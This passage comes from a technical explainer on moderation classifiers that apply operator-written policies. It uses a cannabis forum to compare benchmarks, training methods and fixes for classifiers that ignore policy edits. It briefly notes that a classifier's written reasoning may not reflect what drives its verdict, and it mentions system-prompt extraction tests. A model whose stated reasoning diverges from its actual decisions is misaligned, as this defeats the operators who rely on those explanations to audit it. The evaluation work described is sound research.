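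In the Llama Guard 2 example, stating outright that the customer was engaging with a competitor raised the probability only from 0.148 to 0.202, so missing that evidence explained little of the model's failure.

Song and colleagues suggest that image classifiers have difficulty with regulated goods, brands and privacy partly because these subjects require attention to finer details. This is plausible, but they infer it from differences in scores between subjects. It also doesn't explain the failures under the identity-checking policy, which rarely depends on fine details.

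To test whether the policy is too difficult for the classifier, the staff can cut it down to the edited rule and the sentence that states the default, after checking that this doesn't change the correct verdict. If the classifier now gets the post right, they can restore the other rules a few at a time. They can test the effect of length by adding unrelated rules, and the effect of complexity by adding conditions to the permission.

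A long policy doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. The 8-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard judged 88.4% of cases correctly when the policy had 51 to 100 rules, compared with 89.5% overall. But *AdaGuard* used different cases for different policy lengths, so the cases with long policies may have been easier.

The evidence on complexity is better. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did much worse on the same conversations once the rules had exceptions and conditions. This shows that complexity can cause errors, but not that it explains why a particular classifier keeps flagging cannabis.

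### What the base model can show

Li and colleagues blamed fine-tuning for DynaGuard's failures but did not test its base model. An operator can check whether fine-tuning caused a classifier's failures by running its base model on the same flip pairs, with a prompt format that produces usable verdicts.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, report scores for the same model before and after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, a set of prompts and chatbot replies labeled under one fixed taxonomy. They then tested it on two benchmarks with custom policies:

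- DynaGuardrail, which has nothing to do with DynaGuard despite its name, covers general safety, prompt injection, and bans on financial and tax advice.
- CoSApien has five scenarios whose rules can contradict ordinary safety training, such as a game that permits slurs or a film studio that needs graphic descriptions.

Fine-tuning raised the F1 score on DynaGuardrail from 74.6% to 87.1% and left the score on CoSApien almost unchanged (82.2% before, 81.8% after). So training on a single taxonomy did not noticeably harm the model's performance under other policies. But F1 scores, unlike pair scores, could hide a decline in how well the model responds to edits.

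In OpenAI's comparison, fine-tuning raised both gpt-oss-safeguard models' accuracy under several policies at once, but lowered their scores on some tests of whether they obey the operator over the user. In the forbidden-phrase test described earlier, the smaller model resisted 43.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for its base model, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). On a test of whether a user can extract the system prompt, however, the larger model improved from 83.2% to 99.3%.

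OpenAI says it doesn't know why some scores fell. "Instruction following" seems to cover several abilities, and one can improve while another gets worse, so a lower score on one of these tests doesn't show that a classifier has become worse at applying a policy.

The clearest experimental case of damage is the image model that answered "safe" under every policy after researchers trained it only on examples labeled "safe". For DynaGuard and other classifiers with more ordinary training, the damage is only an inference.

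### Safety training inherited from the base model

If the base model also keeps flagging the licensed shop's offer, the tendency existed before the developers trained the model as a classifier. Many base models have already been trained to refuse requests about drugs and other dangerous subjects, which could plausibly affect how they judge posts. But a model could also have learned to associate drug sales with wrongdoing from ordinary text.

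To separate the two, a developer would have to train the same classifier twice, once from a base model with safety training and once from the same model without it. If only the first classifier kept flagging cannabis content that the policy permits, inherited safety training would be the likely cause. No published experiment seems to have done this, so this cause remains an inference.

Developers can at least partly change the behavior a model inherits from earlier training. In *AdaGuard*, Qwen3Guard-Gen, a safety classifier with a fixed taxonomy, was trained further on varied policies. By the paper's published rates, the 4-billion-parameter version caught only 5 of 267 violations before this training, even with DynaBench's policies in its prompt, and 195 afterward.

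It also wrongly flagged about 81 of the 276 compliant conversations, up from one before. DynaBench mostly tests rules that no safety taxonomy contains, so the result shows that a classifier can learn to flag new things. It is weaker evidence about whether a classifier can learn to allow something it used to flag.

### Training data with only one answer

If every drug offer in the training data is labeled a violation, a classifier can get all of them right without using the policy. *SingGuard* calls this a shortcut from surface patterns in the content to fixed safety labels, and warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the verdict will change.

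Varying the text of the policies may not be enough to prevent this. Li and colleagues designed the training data for LPG so that no two examples had the same list of rules. But when Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule that each item violated, LPG still flagged more than half of the items it had flagged before.

An operator rarely has access to the training data, but can test the same kind of policy edit on different subjects. The forum's staff could ban posts that name a day of the week, such as picnic announcements, and then permit them for licensed shops. If the classifier follows both of these edits but not the equivalent edits for cannabis, it can apply this kind of permission, and something specific to drugs is causing the failure. If it fails on both subjects, a general weakness is more likely.

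Song and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on how training affects this. In the second stage of training PolicyShiftGuard, they gave the model matched prompts with the same image, one under a policy that blocks it and one under a policy that permits it. Part of the training loss applied to the two prompts together:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking) − s(permitting)])

Here s is the model's score for "violation" and m is a margin. The loss is zero only when the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the permitting policy by at least m. If the model gives the image the same score under both policies, the loss is m.

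With this loss, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 76.9% on PolicyShiftBench. Without it, F1 was 59.2%, lower than the 72.9% the model had reached before the second stage. The smaller model's F1 fell from 66.7% to 56.1% without the pair loss.

This is surprising, because the ordinary loss also rewards the model for giving opposite verdicts to the two prompts. Training on both labels for the same image evidently wasn't enough here. The experiment shows that how a developer trains on opposing policies can greatly affect the result. It doesn't directly test whether one-sided data creates a prior, since the researchers didn't train an otherwise identical model on images that always had the same label.

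PolicyShiftGuard's failure under the identity-checking policy more directly suggests that one-sided training data is the cause. This is still an inference, because there is no version trained on both kinds of privacy policy to compare it with.

### Does written reasoning help?

A classifier that writes out its reasoning can find the relevant rule and compare it with the content before it answers. Reasoning seems to help general models, which did better with it both in the deletion probe by Li and colleagues and on PolicyShiftBench.

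Sreedhar and colleagues tested whether training a classifier to reason has the same benefit. They had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write an explanation for each WildGuardMix example. They then trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write an explanation before its verdict and another to give only the verdict.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DynaGuardrail, F1 | CoSApien, F1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
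| Before fine-tuning | 74.6% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 87.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Trained to reason first | 87.6% | 88.2% | 87.8% |

The researchers report gains of 3 to 4% on custom policies. Almost all the improvement came from CoSApien, whose policies conflict most with ordinary safety training. They attribute the small gain on DynaGuardrail to overlap between its policies and the training taxonomy.

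The CoSApien result warrants some caution because the benchmark appears to be small. In its language scenario, models often score 94.4%, 97.3% or 100%. If the scenario had about 18 violations, these would be the F1 scores for two errors, one error and none, so a few items could move a scenario's score by several points.

WildGuard, which receives no policy, scored 75.5% on CoSApien, so a model can get many items right without using the policy. The benefit also nearly disappeared with a smaller base model, Gemma-3-4B. Its overall score rose only from 83.1% to 83.4%, and its score on the tax advice policy fell from 87.4% to 74.5%.

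Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a Llama model that could answer with or without reasoning, which allows a cleaner comparison because the model is the same in both cases. On CoSApien, it scored 86.5% with reasoning and 83.2% without, which suggests that writing out the reasoning helps modestly. On DynaGuardrail, it scored slightly lower with reasoning (87.0%) than without (87.7%).

Reasoning increased the time per item by 171%, from 0.019 seconds to about 0.05. Training on one-sentence explanations reduced the increase to 35%, but the CoSApien score fell from 88.2% to 83.7%.

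Song and colleagues conclude that training PolicyShiftGuard to answer directly works better than training it on written reasoning. After the first stage of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's pair score averaged 70% when it had learned to answer directly and about 51% when it had learned to reason.

One possible reason is that an explanation contains far more words than a verdict, so most of the training signal goes into imitating the explanation. AdaGuard tries to avoid this problem by assigning two thirds of the weight in reinforcement learning to the verdict and its formatting, however long the explanation is. The paper doesn't test this choice separately.

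An operator can't assume from these results that reasoning will help. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum's staff can check this by running the same flip pairs at low, medium and high reasoning effort and comparing the pair scores.

### Does the reasoning show what drove the verdict?

A classifier's written reasoning may not show why a verdict does not move. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may not reflect the supplied policy, and *AdaGuard* cautions that its explanations are not verified accounts of the model's internal computation.

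The way developers produce training explanations is another reason for doubt. Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct label and asked it to explain why the label was correct. Li and colleagues also gave their teacher model the correct verdict first. A classifier trained on these explanations learns to write good reasons for a verdict that someone else has already chosen.

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that disagree with the verdict that follows. In under-enforcement, the explanation identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe". In over-enforcement, the explanation supports allowing the content but the verdict is "unsafe". A classifier that correctly described the shop's license and the permission, then flagged the offer anyway, would be over-enforcing.

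A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on two questions: whether the explanation applies the policy correctly, and whether the verdict follows from the explanation. Both questions are necessary because a verdict can follow from an explanation that misapplies the policy, as when the classifier flags the shop by citing a cannabis ban that the forum has deleted.

A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way made both kinds of enforcement error. Wang and colleagues reduced these errors by training on explanations with high consistency scores, then adjusting the parts of the model that most affected its explanations and verdicts. The parts that affected explanations only partly overlapped with those that affected verdicts, which may help explain why a model's explanation doesn't always match its verdict.

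The improvement from the second step was small. On prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model's consistency score rose from 9.11 to 9.39 and its F1 from 81.10% to 81.58%. The judge's scores may be too imprecise to support the consistency gain, because the untrained model scored 8.02 in one published comparison and 8.39 in another.

The judge's instructions also set a higher standard for explanations of "unharmful" verdicts. These must rule out every potential harm, while explanations of "harmful" verdicts need only one chain of evidence. An explanation consisting only of "the policy permits licensed shops to sell cannabis" could lose points even though it was correct and sufficient.

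A more consistent classifier can also be less accurate. A standard method of training on preferred answers scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 compared with 9.36) but lower on F1 for prompts (80.69% compared with 81.58%). Wang and colleagues kept the same policy throughout, so their results don't show whether a classifier's explanations or verdicts would change correctly if the policy were edited.

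The forum's staff can still treat an explanation as a clue and test it. If gpt-oss-safeguard cites a federal ban on cannabis, they can add "Federal law does not affect whether a post is allowed here" to the policy and see whether the score falls. Because the model's weights are public, they can also replace its reasoning with a passage that applies the permission correctly and have it produce only the verdict. If it still answers "violation", the written reasoning isn't controlling the verdict. If it answers "no violation", the written reasoning can affect the verdict, but the classifier's own explanations may affect it less than the staff's passage did.

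## Rewriting the policy or retraining the classifier

If the cannabis forum's staff find out why the classifier keeps flagging licensed shops, they can rewrite the policy or move the decision threshold in an afternoon. Retraining needs labeled data and computing power, so it makes sense only if the quicker changes fail on the same flip pairs.

### Writing a policy the classifier can apply

OpenAI wrote its guide for gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a group that publishes open-source moderation tools. Besides the four-part structure described earlier, the guide recommends using headers and clear categories rather than writing the policy as an essay. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000. Adding more policies to the prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy, so a forum whose main concern is drugs may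 do better to run its drug policy alone. OpenAI bases the recommended length on "early testing" and publishes no figures, so operators should check it on their own posts.

The guide also tells policy writers to:

- avoid words like "generally" and "usually";
- state which rule wins when two conflict;
- send ambiguous cases to a person;
- give four to six short examples, some on each side of the line;
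- ask for the identifier of the violated rule if they need to track it.

Suppose the forum's rule says: "Posts selling cannabis are generally not allowed unless they come from a legitimate business." The rule doesn't say when the exception to "generally" applies, what makes a business legitimate, or whether a post that only mentions prices counts as selling. A more precise version might be:

> An offer is a post saying that something is available to buy, trade or collect. A licensed retailer is an account with the "verified retailer" tag.
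>
> D1. Offers of cocaine, heroin or stolen medicines are violations.
>
> D2. Offers of cannabis are violations unless P1 applies.
>
> P1. A licensed retailer may offer cannabis if the post says that the cannabis has passed testing and that buyers must be 21 or over. If the post leaves out either statement, P1 does not apply.
>
> A post that breaks D1 is a violation even if P1 also applies. The forum allows everything that no rule prohibits.

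The staff can then add examples that differ by one fact.

| Post | Account tag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Tested flower, $35 an eighth, 21 and over." | Verified retailer | No violation |
| "Tested flower, $35 an eighth, 21 and over." | None | Violation |
| "Flower, $35 an eighth, 21 and over." | Verified retailer | Violation |
| "What do people pay for an eighth these days?" | None | No violation |

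The first two rows show that the tag matters, and the first and third show that the statement about testing does too. The staff shouldn't reuse these posts in their test, because the classifier could copy the answers from the policy.

### OpenAI's teen-safety policies as a model

Operators can adapt a published policy instead of writing one from scratch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and other reasoning models. The policies were written with advice from outside groups, including Common Sense Media, and cover six areas, one of which is age-restricted goods and services.

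The guide prints the full policy on dangerous activities, which defines its terms, lists allowed content, describes three kinds of violation with examples, and ends with rules for ambiguous cases. Some of the examples are very similar. Asking where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, is allowed, but asking where to buy it "to try the challenge" is a violation because of the stated purpose.

A developer should fix the policy's flaws before copying it. It first asks for one of two answers, VALID or INVALID, but later says that each item gets one of four labels, DC0 to DC3. This conflicts with the guide's own advice to specify exactly what the model should return. The policy is also longer than the guide recommends, at roughly 800 words.

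OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and gives no accuracy figures for them. The policies mostly prohibit things that ordinary safety training already discourages, so a classifier could apply them well and still ignore the forum's permission for licensed shops.

Better wording helps when the classifier misreads the policy, but it may do little against a training prior. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced a prohibition with an explicit permission, only 7.1% of LPG's verdicts changed. If a short, plain permission fails on most flip pairs, rewriting it again probably won't solve the problem.

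### Moving the threshold

Editing the policy lowers some classifiers' scores, but not enough to change the verdict. In that case, the operator can raise the threshold. The scores in the table are invented. They are based on the previous section's simplified model, in which the permission either lowers the log-odds of a violation by 2 or has no effect.

| Post | Correct verdict | Score if the permission has some effect | Score if it has none |
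|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed shop offers cannabis | No violation | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Unlicensed member offers cannabis | Violation | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Member offers cocaine | Violation | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Member makes a coded offer of stolen pills | Violation | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If the permission has some effect, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets the licensed shop's post through and still catches the unlicensed member's post and the cocaine post. If it has no effect, the scores don't separate the shop's post from the unlicensed member's, so any threshold that passes the first also passes the second.

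At the higher threshold, the classifier also misses the coded offer of stolen pills, which it caught at the old one. With ShieldGemma, the staff run the classifier once for each rule, so they can avoid this by raising the threshold for the cannabis rule and leaving the others at 0.5.

The staff need one set of labeled posts to choose the threshold and a separate set to test it. They also need a usable score. OpenAI's guide shows gpt-oss-safeguard returning a "confidence" field with the value "high", but the model generates that word as text rather than measuring a probability. Running the model several times on each post and counting its verdicts is probably a safer way to get a score.

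### Training on policies that contradict each other

A developer can weaken a training prior by training the classifier on examples where relying on that prior gives the wrong answer. Meta did this on a small scale for the first Llama Guard when it removed categories and relabeled the content. In December 2025, Chakrabarti and colleagues applied the idea to whole policies with CoPE, a classifier they fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They call the method Contradictory Example Training.

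Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and a label. The same content appears under several policies that require different labels. Suppose an offer of cannabis appears under 20 policies, 10 of which prohibit it. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer every time, so it gets half right. If 16 of the 20 prohibit the offer, always answering "violation" gets 80% right, so training rewards using the policy much less. The balance of labels therefore matters, but Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report it.

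They started with one moderately strict seed policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, and wrote four variations of each, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five small changes to each of the resulting five policies, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. This gave about 15 to 25 variants per seed policy.

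The small policy changes are important because a classifier could handle the larger ones by estimating how strict the policy sounds and how bad the content looks, then flagging the content if it seems bad enough. That shortcut fails when two policies are almost identical and only one protects the group that a post attacks.

Chakrabarti and colleagues claim that the contradictory labels make it impossible to succeed by memorizing patterns. That claim is too strong, because a model could memorize which labels go with each training policy. Only a test on held-out policies can rule out this kind of memorization.

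### How CoPE's developers labeled the data

The method needs policies with clear answers, because a vague policy lets the classifier fall back on general impressions. Chakrabarti and colleagues used disagreements between two wordings of a policy to find unclear passages. They call this Binocular Labeling, and it works as follows:

1. The team writes a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it with as many different words as possible and the same meaning. The team makes light corrections.
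3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a set of content under the rewritten policy.
4. SafetyKit labels the same content under the original policy.
5. The team reads only the items with different labels and keeps the label that better fits the original policy.
6. The team clarifies the original policy and repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

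After the last round, people correct the remaining discrepancies.

Suppose SafetyKit labels 1,000 posts and flags 200 under each wording, including 180 that it flags under both. The F1 between the two sets is 2 × 180 ÷ (200 + 200), or 0.9. The team only has to read the 40 posts whose labels differ, instead of all 1,000.

But nobody reads the posts that get the same label under both wordings. If GPT-4 had a prior against cannabis, SafetyKit might flag a permitted offer under both, and the wrong label would enter the training data unreviewed. In one place, the paper describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among humans, but the procedure calculates it from two sets of machine labels. A team that copied the method should also read a random sample of the posts whose labels match.

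The forum's staff can use the same loop without training anything. They can have a language model reword their policy, then run their classifier under both versions and read the posts whose verdicts differ. Those posts will often show staff a phrase that needs a definition.

### CoPE's results

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on content and policy variants they had kept out of training, and on Ethos, a public hate speech dataset. The table shows F1 scores, with dashes where they published none.

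| Test | CoPE | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own data | 91% | 80% | 74% | 87% |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Sexual content, own data | 89% | 85% | 60% | 82% |
| Self-harm, own data | 88% | 78% | 73% | 88% |
| Toxic speech, own data | 90% | – | – | 75% |
| Harassment, own data | 73% | 52% | – | 30% |

CoPE beat ShieldGemma on hate speech by 11 points on the developers' own data but by only 2 points on Ethos. One possible reason is that the same labeling process produced both CoPE's training labels and the developers' test labels, so CoPE may have learned patterns specific to that process as well as how to read policies. Another is that Ethos uses a fairly conventional idea of hate speech. A classifier's priors usually match conventional policies, so a classifier that ignored the policy could also do well on Ethos. The near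 tie there is therefore weak evidence for or against CoPE following the written policy.

CoPE did worst on harassment, with 69% precision and 78% recall. The researchers don't know whether this was due to inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject. They list drug sales among the subjects they tested but publish no score for that subject, so the cannabis forum would have to run its own test.

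CoPE's developers publish no pair score either, though they could calculate one from verdicts they already have, because the test data contain the same content under contradictory policies. The score would be especially useful because the lead authors work for Zentropi, which builds CoPE. The model is public, so others can also run the test.

### Training on both sides of a flip pair

CoPE's training data keeps two contradictory examples about the same post as separate items, while PolicyShiftGuard's second training stage links such examples in pairs. Song and colleagues gave the model 1,908 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same image, but one has a policy that blocks it and the other has a policy that permits it. The pair loss from the previous section is the amount by which the gap between the two "violation" scores falls short of the required margin, m. Suppose m is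 2 and the model flags any image with a score above zero. The table shows three possible states of the model for one image.

| Score under blocking policy | Score under permitting policy | Difference | Pair loss | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Flags both |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0 | Flags both |
| 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 | Flags only the blocked image |

In the first row, the policy barely affects the score, so the pair loss pushes the two scores apart. In the second row, the scores are far enough apart for the pair loss to be zero, but the model still wrongly flags the permitted image. The pair loss compares the scores only with each other, not with the threshold, so Song and colleagues combine it with losses that reward the correct verdict on each prompt and the correct name for the violated category.

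The second stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pair score on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4%, but its score on policies like those in its training fell from 83.1% to 73.8%. The 3-billion-parameter model's pair score on held-out policies didn't improve, going from 52.2% to 50.5%.

In the first stage, Song and colleagues shuffled the policies and changed their identifiers to stop the model from relying on a policy's position or name. This raised the larger model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its held-out pair score by 9.7. Ordinary fine-tuning without the shuffling must therefore have reached a pair score of about 67%, only 3 points below the finished model. With 152 images in the held-out half, that difference could be chance. The full method produced a clearly higher average F1 (76.9% compared with 65.7%), but most of the improvement in the held-out pair score seems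 to come from ordinary fine-tuning on varied policies.

A model also learns from matched pairs only the distinctions they contain. Of the 3,816 prompts in the second stage, 104 concerned drugs and other regulated goods, compared with 1,188 about violence and hate. All the drug policies available for training blocked cannabis, so the model could not have learned from the drug pairs that a policy might allow it. A developer who wanted PolicyShiftGuard to work for a cannabis shop should add pairs that differ only in whether the policy allows cannabis.

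### Relabeling content after editing a rule

*SingGuard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a broader way to generate such examples. The developers start with content that has a label under the default policy. They edit a rule by adding an exemption, widening its scope or changing the evidence it requires, then relabel the content. They also write rules that the default taxonomy doesn't contain. A language model proposes each new rule and the verdict it should produce, and other models check both.

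These counterfactual labels include items that stay safe, items that stay unsafe, and items that change in each direction. The developers also vary the form of the policy by showing all the rules, only one, or a rewritten version. This makes it harder for the classifier to rely on a rule's title or position.

SingGuard can give a quick verdict or reason through the rules before it answers. Its developers noticed that when the model begins with "safe" or "unsafe", the reasoning that follows might only justify that first word. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, they therefore based the reward on the final answer and excluded the first word from the update. Four fifths of the reward depends on the final verdict and one fifth on naming the right rule.

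The developers tested 500 items for each of four cases and compared SingGuard with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

| Default verdict and verdict under the active policy | Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy | SingGuard with reasoning, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in both | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| No violation in either | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Violation becomes permitted | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Permitted content becomes a violation | 38.0% | 57.0% |
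| Average | 64.7% | 74.2% |

SingGuard caught 66% of all violations, compared with 45% for the general model, and its false alarm rate was only slightly higher, at 18% compared with 16%. A lower threshold for flagging content therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement. Almost all the benefit came from catching more violations, including violations of new rules. The two models performed about equally well on content that the active policy no longer prohibits.

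This is the case that matters to the cannabis forum, but the test covers only part of it. In those 500 items, the active policy contains no rule that matches the content, so none of them tests an explicit permission, such as the forum's rule for licensed shops. SingGuard's training data included added exemptions, so the model may handle permissions better than this result suggests.

### Rewarding verdicts and naming rules

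SafeGuard-VL, the image classifier from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, also relies heavily on reinforcement learning. In the full method, the developers first train the model to describe harmful images in detail, without asking for a verdict. They then give it an image and a policy, have it produce several answers, and make the answers with the correct verdict more likely.

As described earlier, ordinary fine-tuning on only the most permissive policy made the model answer "safe" every time. Reinforcement learning on the same policy did not cause this, and the model's scores under the other four policies fell by less than 5 points or stayed about the same. But its accuracy under the permissive policy rose only from 47.5% to 50.0%. On the strictest policy, reinforcement learning raised F1 by only 2.5 points, compared with 14 for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may have preserved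 the model's other abilities mainly because it changed the model less.

Li and colleagues tried another way to tie the verdict to the policy text. Their classifier, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), has to name the rule that the content violates. The list of rules changes from one training example to the next, so the classifier has to find the relevant rule in the current policy instead of memorizing, for example, that rule 4 is always about drugs.

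The tests by Sadhu and colleagues suggest that this taught LPG to find the rule but not to follow it reliably. This may be because a classifier that has to cite a rule only when it flags something, and not when it judges content "safe", gets little practice in citing permissions. Developers could also require it to name the permission that makes content acceptable, though nobody seems to have tested this change separately.

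### Which training works on new policies?

The published tests use different content, policies and measures, so their scores don't form a ranking.

| Classifier | Test on policies outside its training | Comparison model | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | Held-out variants on hate speech, F1 | 80% (ShieldGemma 9B) | 91% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 12 held-out image policies, pair score | 0% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 70.4% |
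| SingGuard with reasoning | Edited and new rules, accuracy | 64.7% (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 74.2% |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | Five image policies, average score | 48.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 45.6% |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B and SafeGuard-VL are easier to compare because both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and were tested under the same five image policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7%, while SafeGuard-VL reached 49.4% even with edited images added to its training data. That favors training on matched policies, although the training sets also differed in other ways. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* doesn't report a five-policy score for the complete version of SafeGuard-VL, which has both training stages.

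CoPE's held-out policies are variants of the same seed policies that produced its training data, so they probably resemble the training policies more than an operator's own policy would. The same is probably true of PolicyShiftGuard's held-out policies.

The most useful training data for the forum would be real posts that the staff have labeled under both the old and new rules. The staff should keep some policies out of training entirely, because testing new posts under policies used in training wouldn't show whether the classifier can handle the next rule change. They should also check that it still flags heroin under every policy. If it doesn't, the training may have made it more lenient about drugs in general.

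### A filter for one policy

An operator whose rules rarely change may not need a policy-conditioned classifier. It can instead train a conventional filter on its own policy, using a method such as PAM (Policy Aligned Moderation). If the labels are right, the training prior is no longer a problem, because the filter has learned the operator's own rules.

OpenAI acknowledges that such a filter may also be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and the filter is faster and cheaper to run. Speed matters more as traffic grows. In *SingGuard*'s tests, a verdict with full reasoning took 7.28 seconds and a quick verdict took 0.43 seconds. At those speeds, processing 10,000 posts one at a time would take about 20 hours with full reasoning or 72 minutes with quick verdicts. CoPE, which answers with a single token in under 0.2 seconds, would take less than 34 minutes, so an operator can sometimes get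 a fast classifier without giving up the written policy.

SingGuard also has a hybrid mode that reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain. It averages 0.67 seconds and is nearly as accurate as full reasoning on the policy-change test (73.8% compared with 74.2%). But a strong training prior can make a wrong first verdict look certain. If the classifier is 98% confident that a licensed shop's offer is unsafe, it may stop before reasoning about the rule that permits the offer. After an edit, the staff should use full reasoning for posts on the affected subject, at least until they have tested the hybrid mode on flip pairs.

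A filter trained for one policy needs new labels and more training every time the rules change. A policy-conditioned model can help by labeling posts under the new policy. People then check the labels, and the developer retrains the filter. But any prior in the labeling model can pass into the filter, so the human check should concentrate on posts whose correct verdict has changed.

### A general model with retrieved policy text

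*CourtGuard* gives a general model retrieved policy text instead of training a classifier for the policy. This suits an organization with many long policies that change often, because it can apply new rules as soon as it replaces a document. The approach also avoids any priors that safety fine-tuning would add. However, the general model may have its own priors, and even the best general models failed about half of the image flip pairs described earlier.

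Retrieval can also cause errors that look like the effect of a training prior. If the search finds the forum's ban on cannabis offers but misses the permission for licensed shops in another document, the model would flag a licensed shop because it correctly applied an incomplete policy. Storing each exception next to its rule reduces this risk, and logging the retrieved text lets staff check whether the model received the permission.

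The cannabis forum has a short policy, so it doesn't need retrieval. While the staff are still changing the rules, they could give a general model the whole policy for posts about drugs and leave other posts to a cheaper filter. If the rules settle down and traffic grows, they can train their own filter on the decisions that people have checked.
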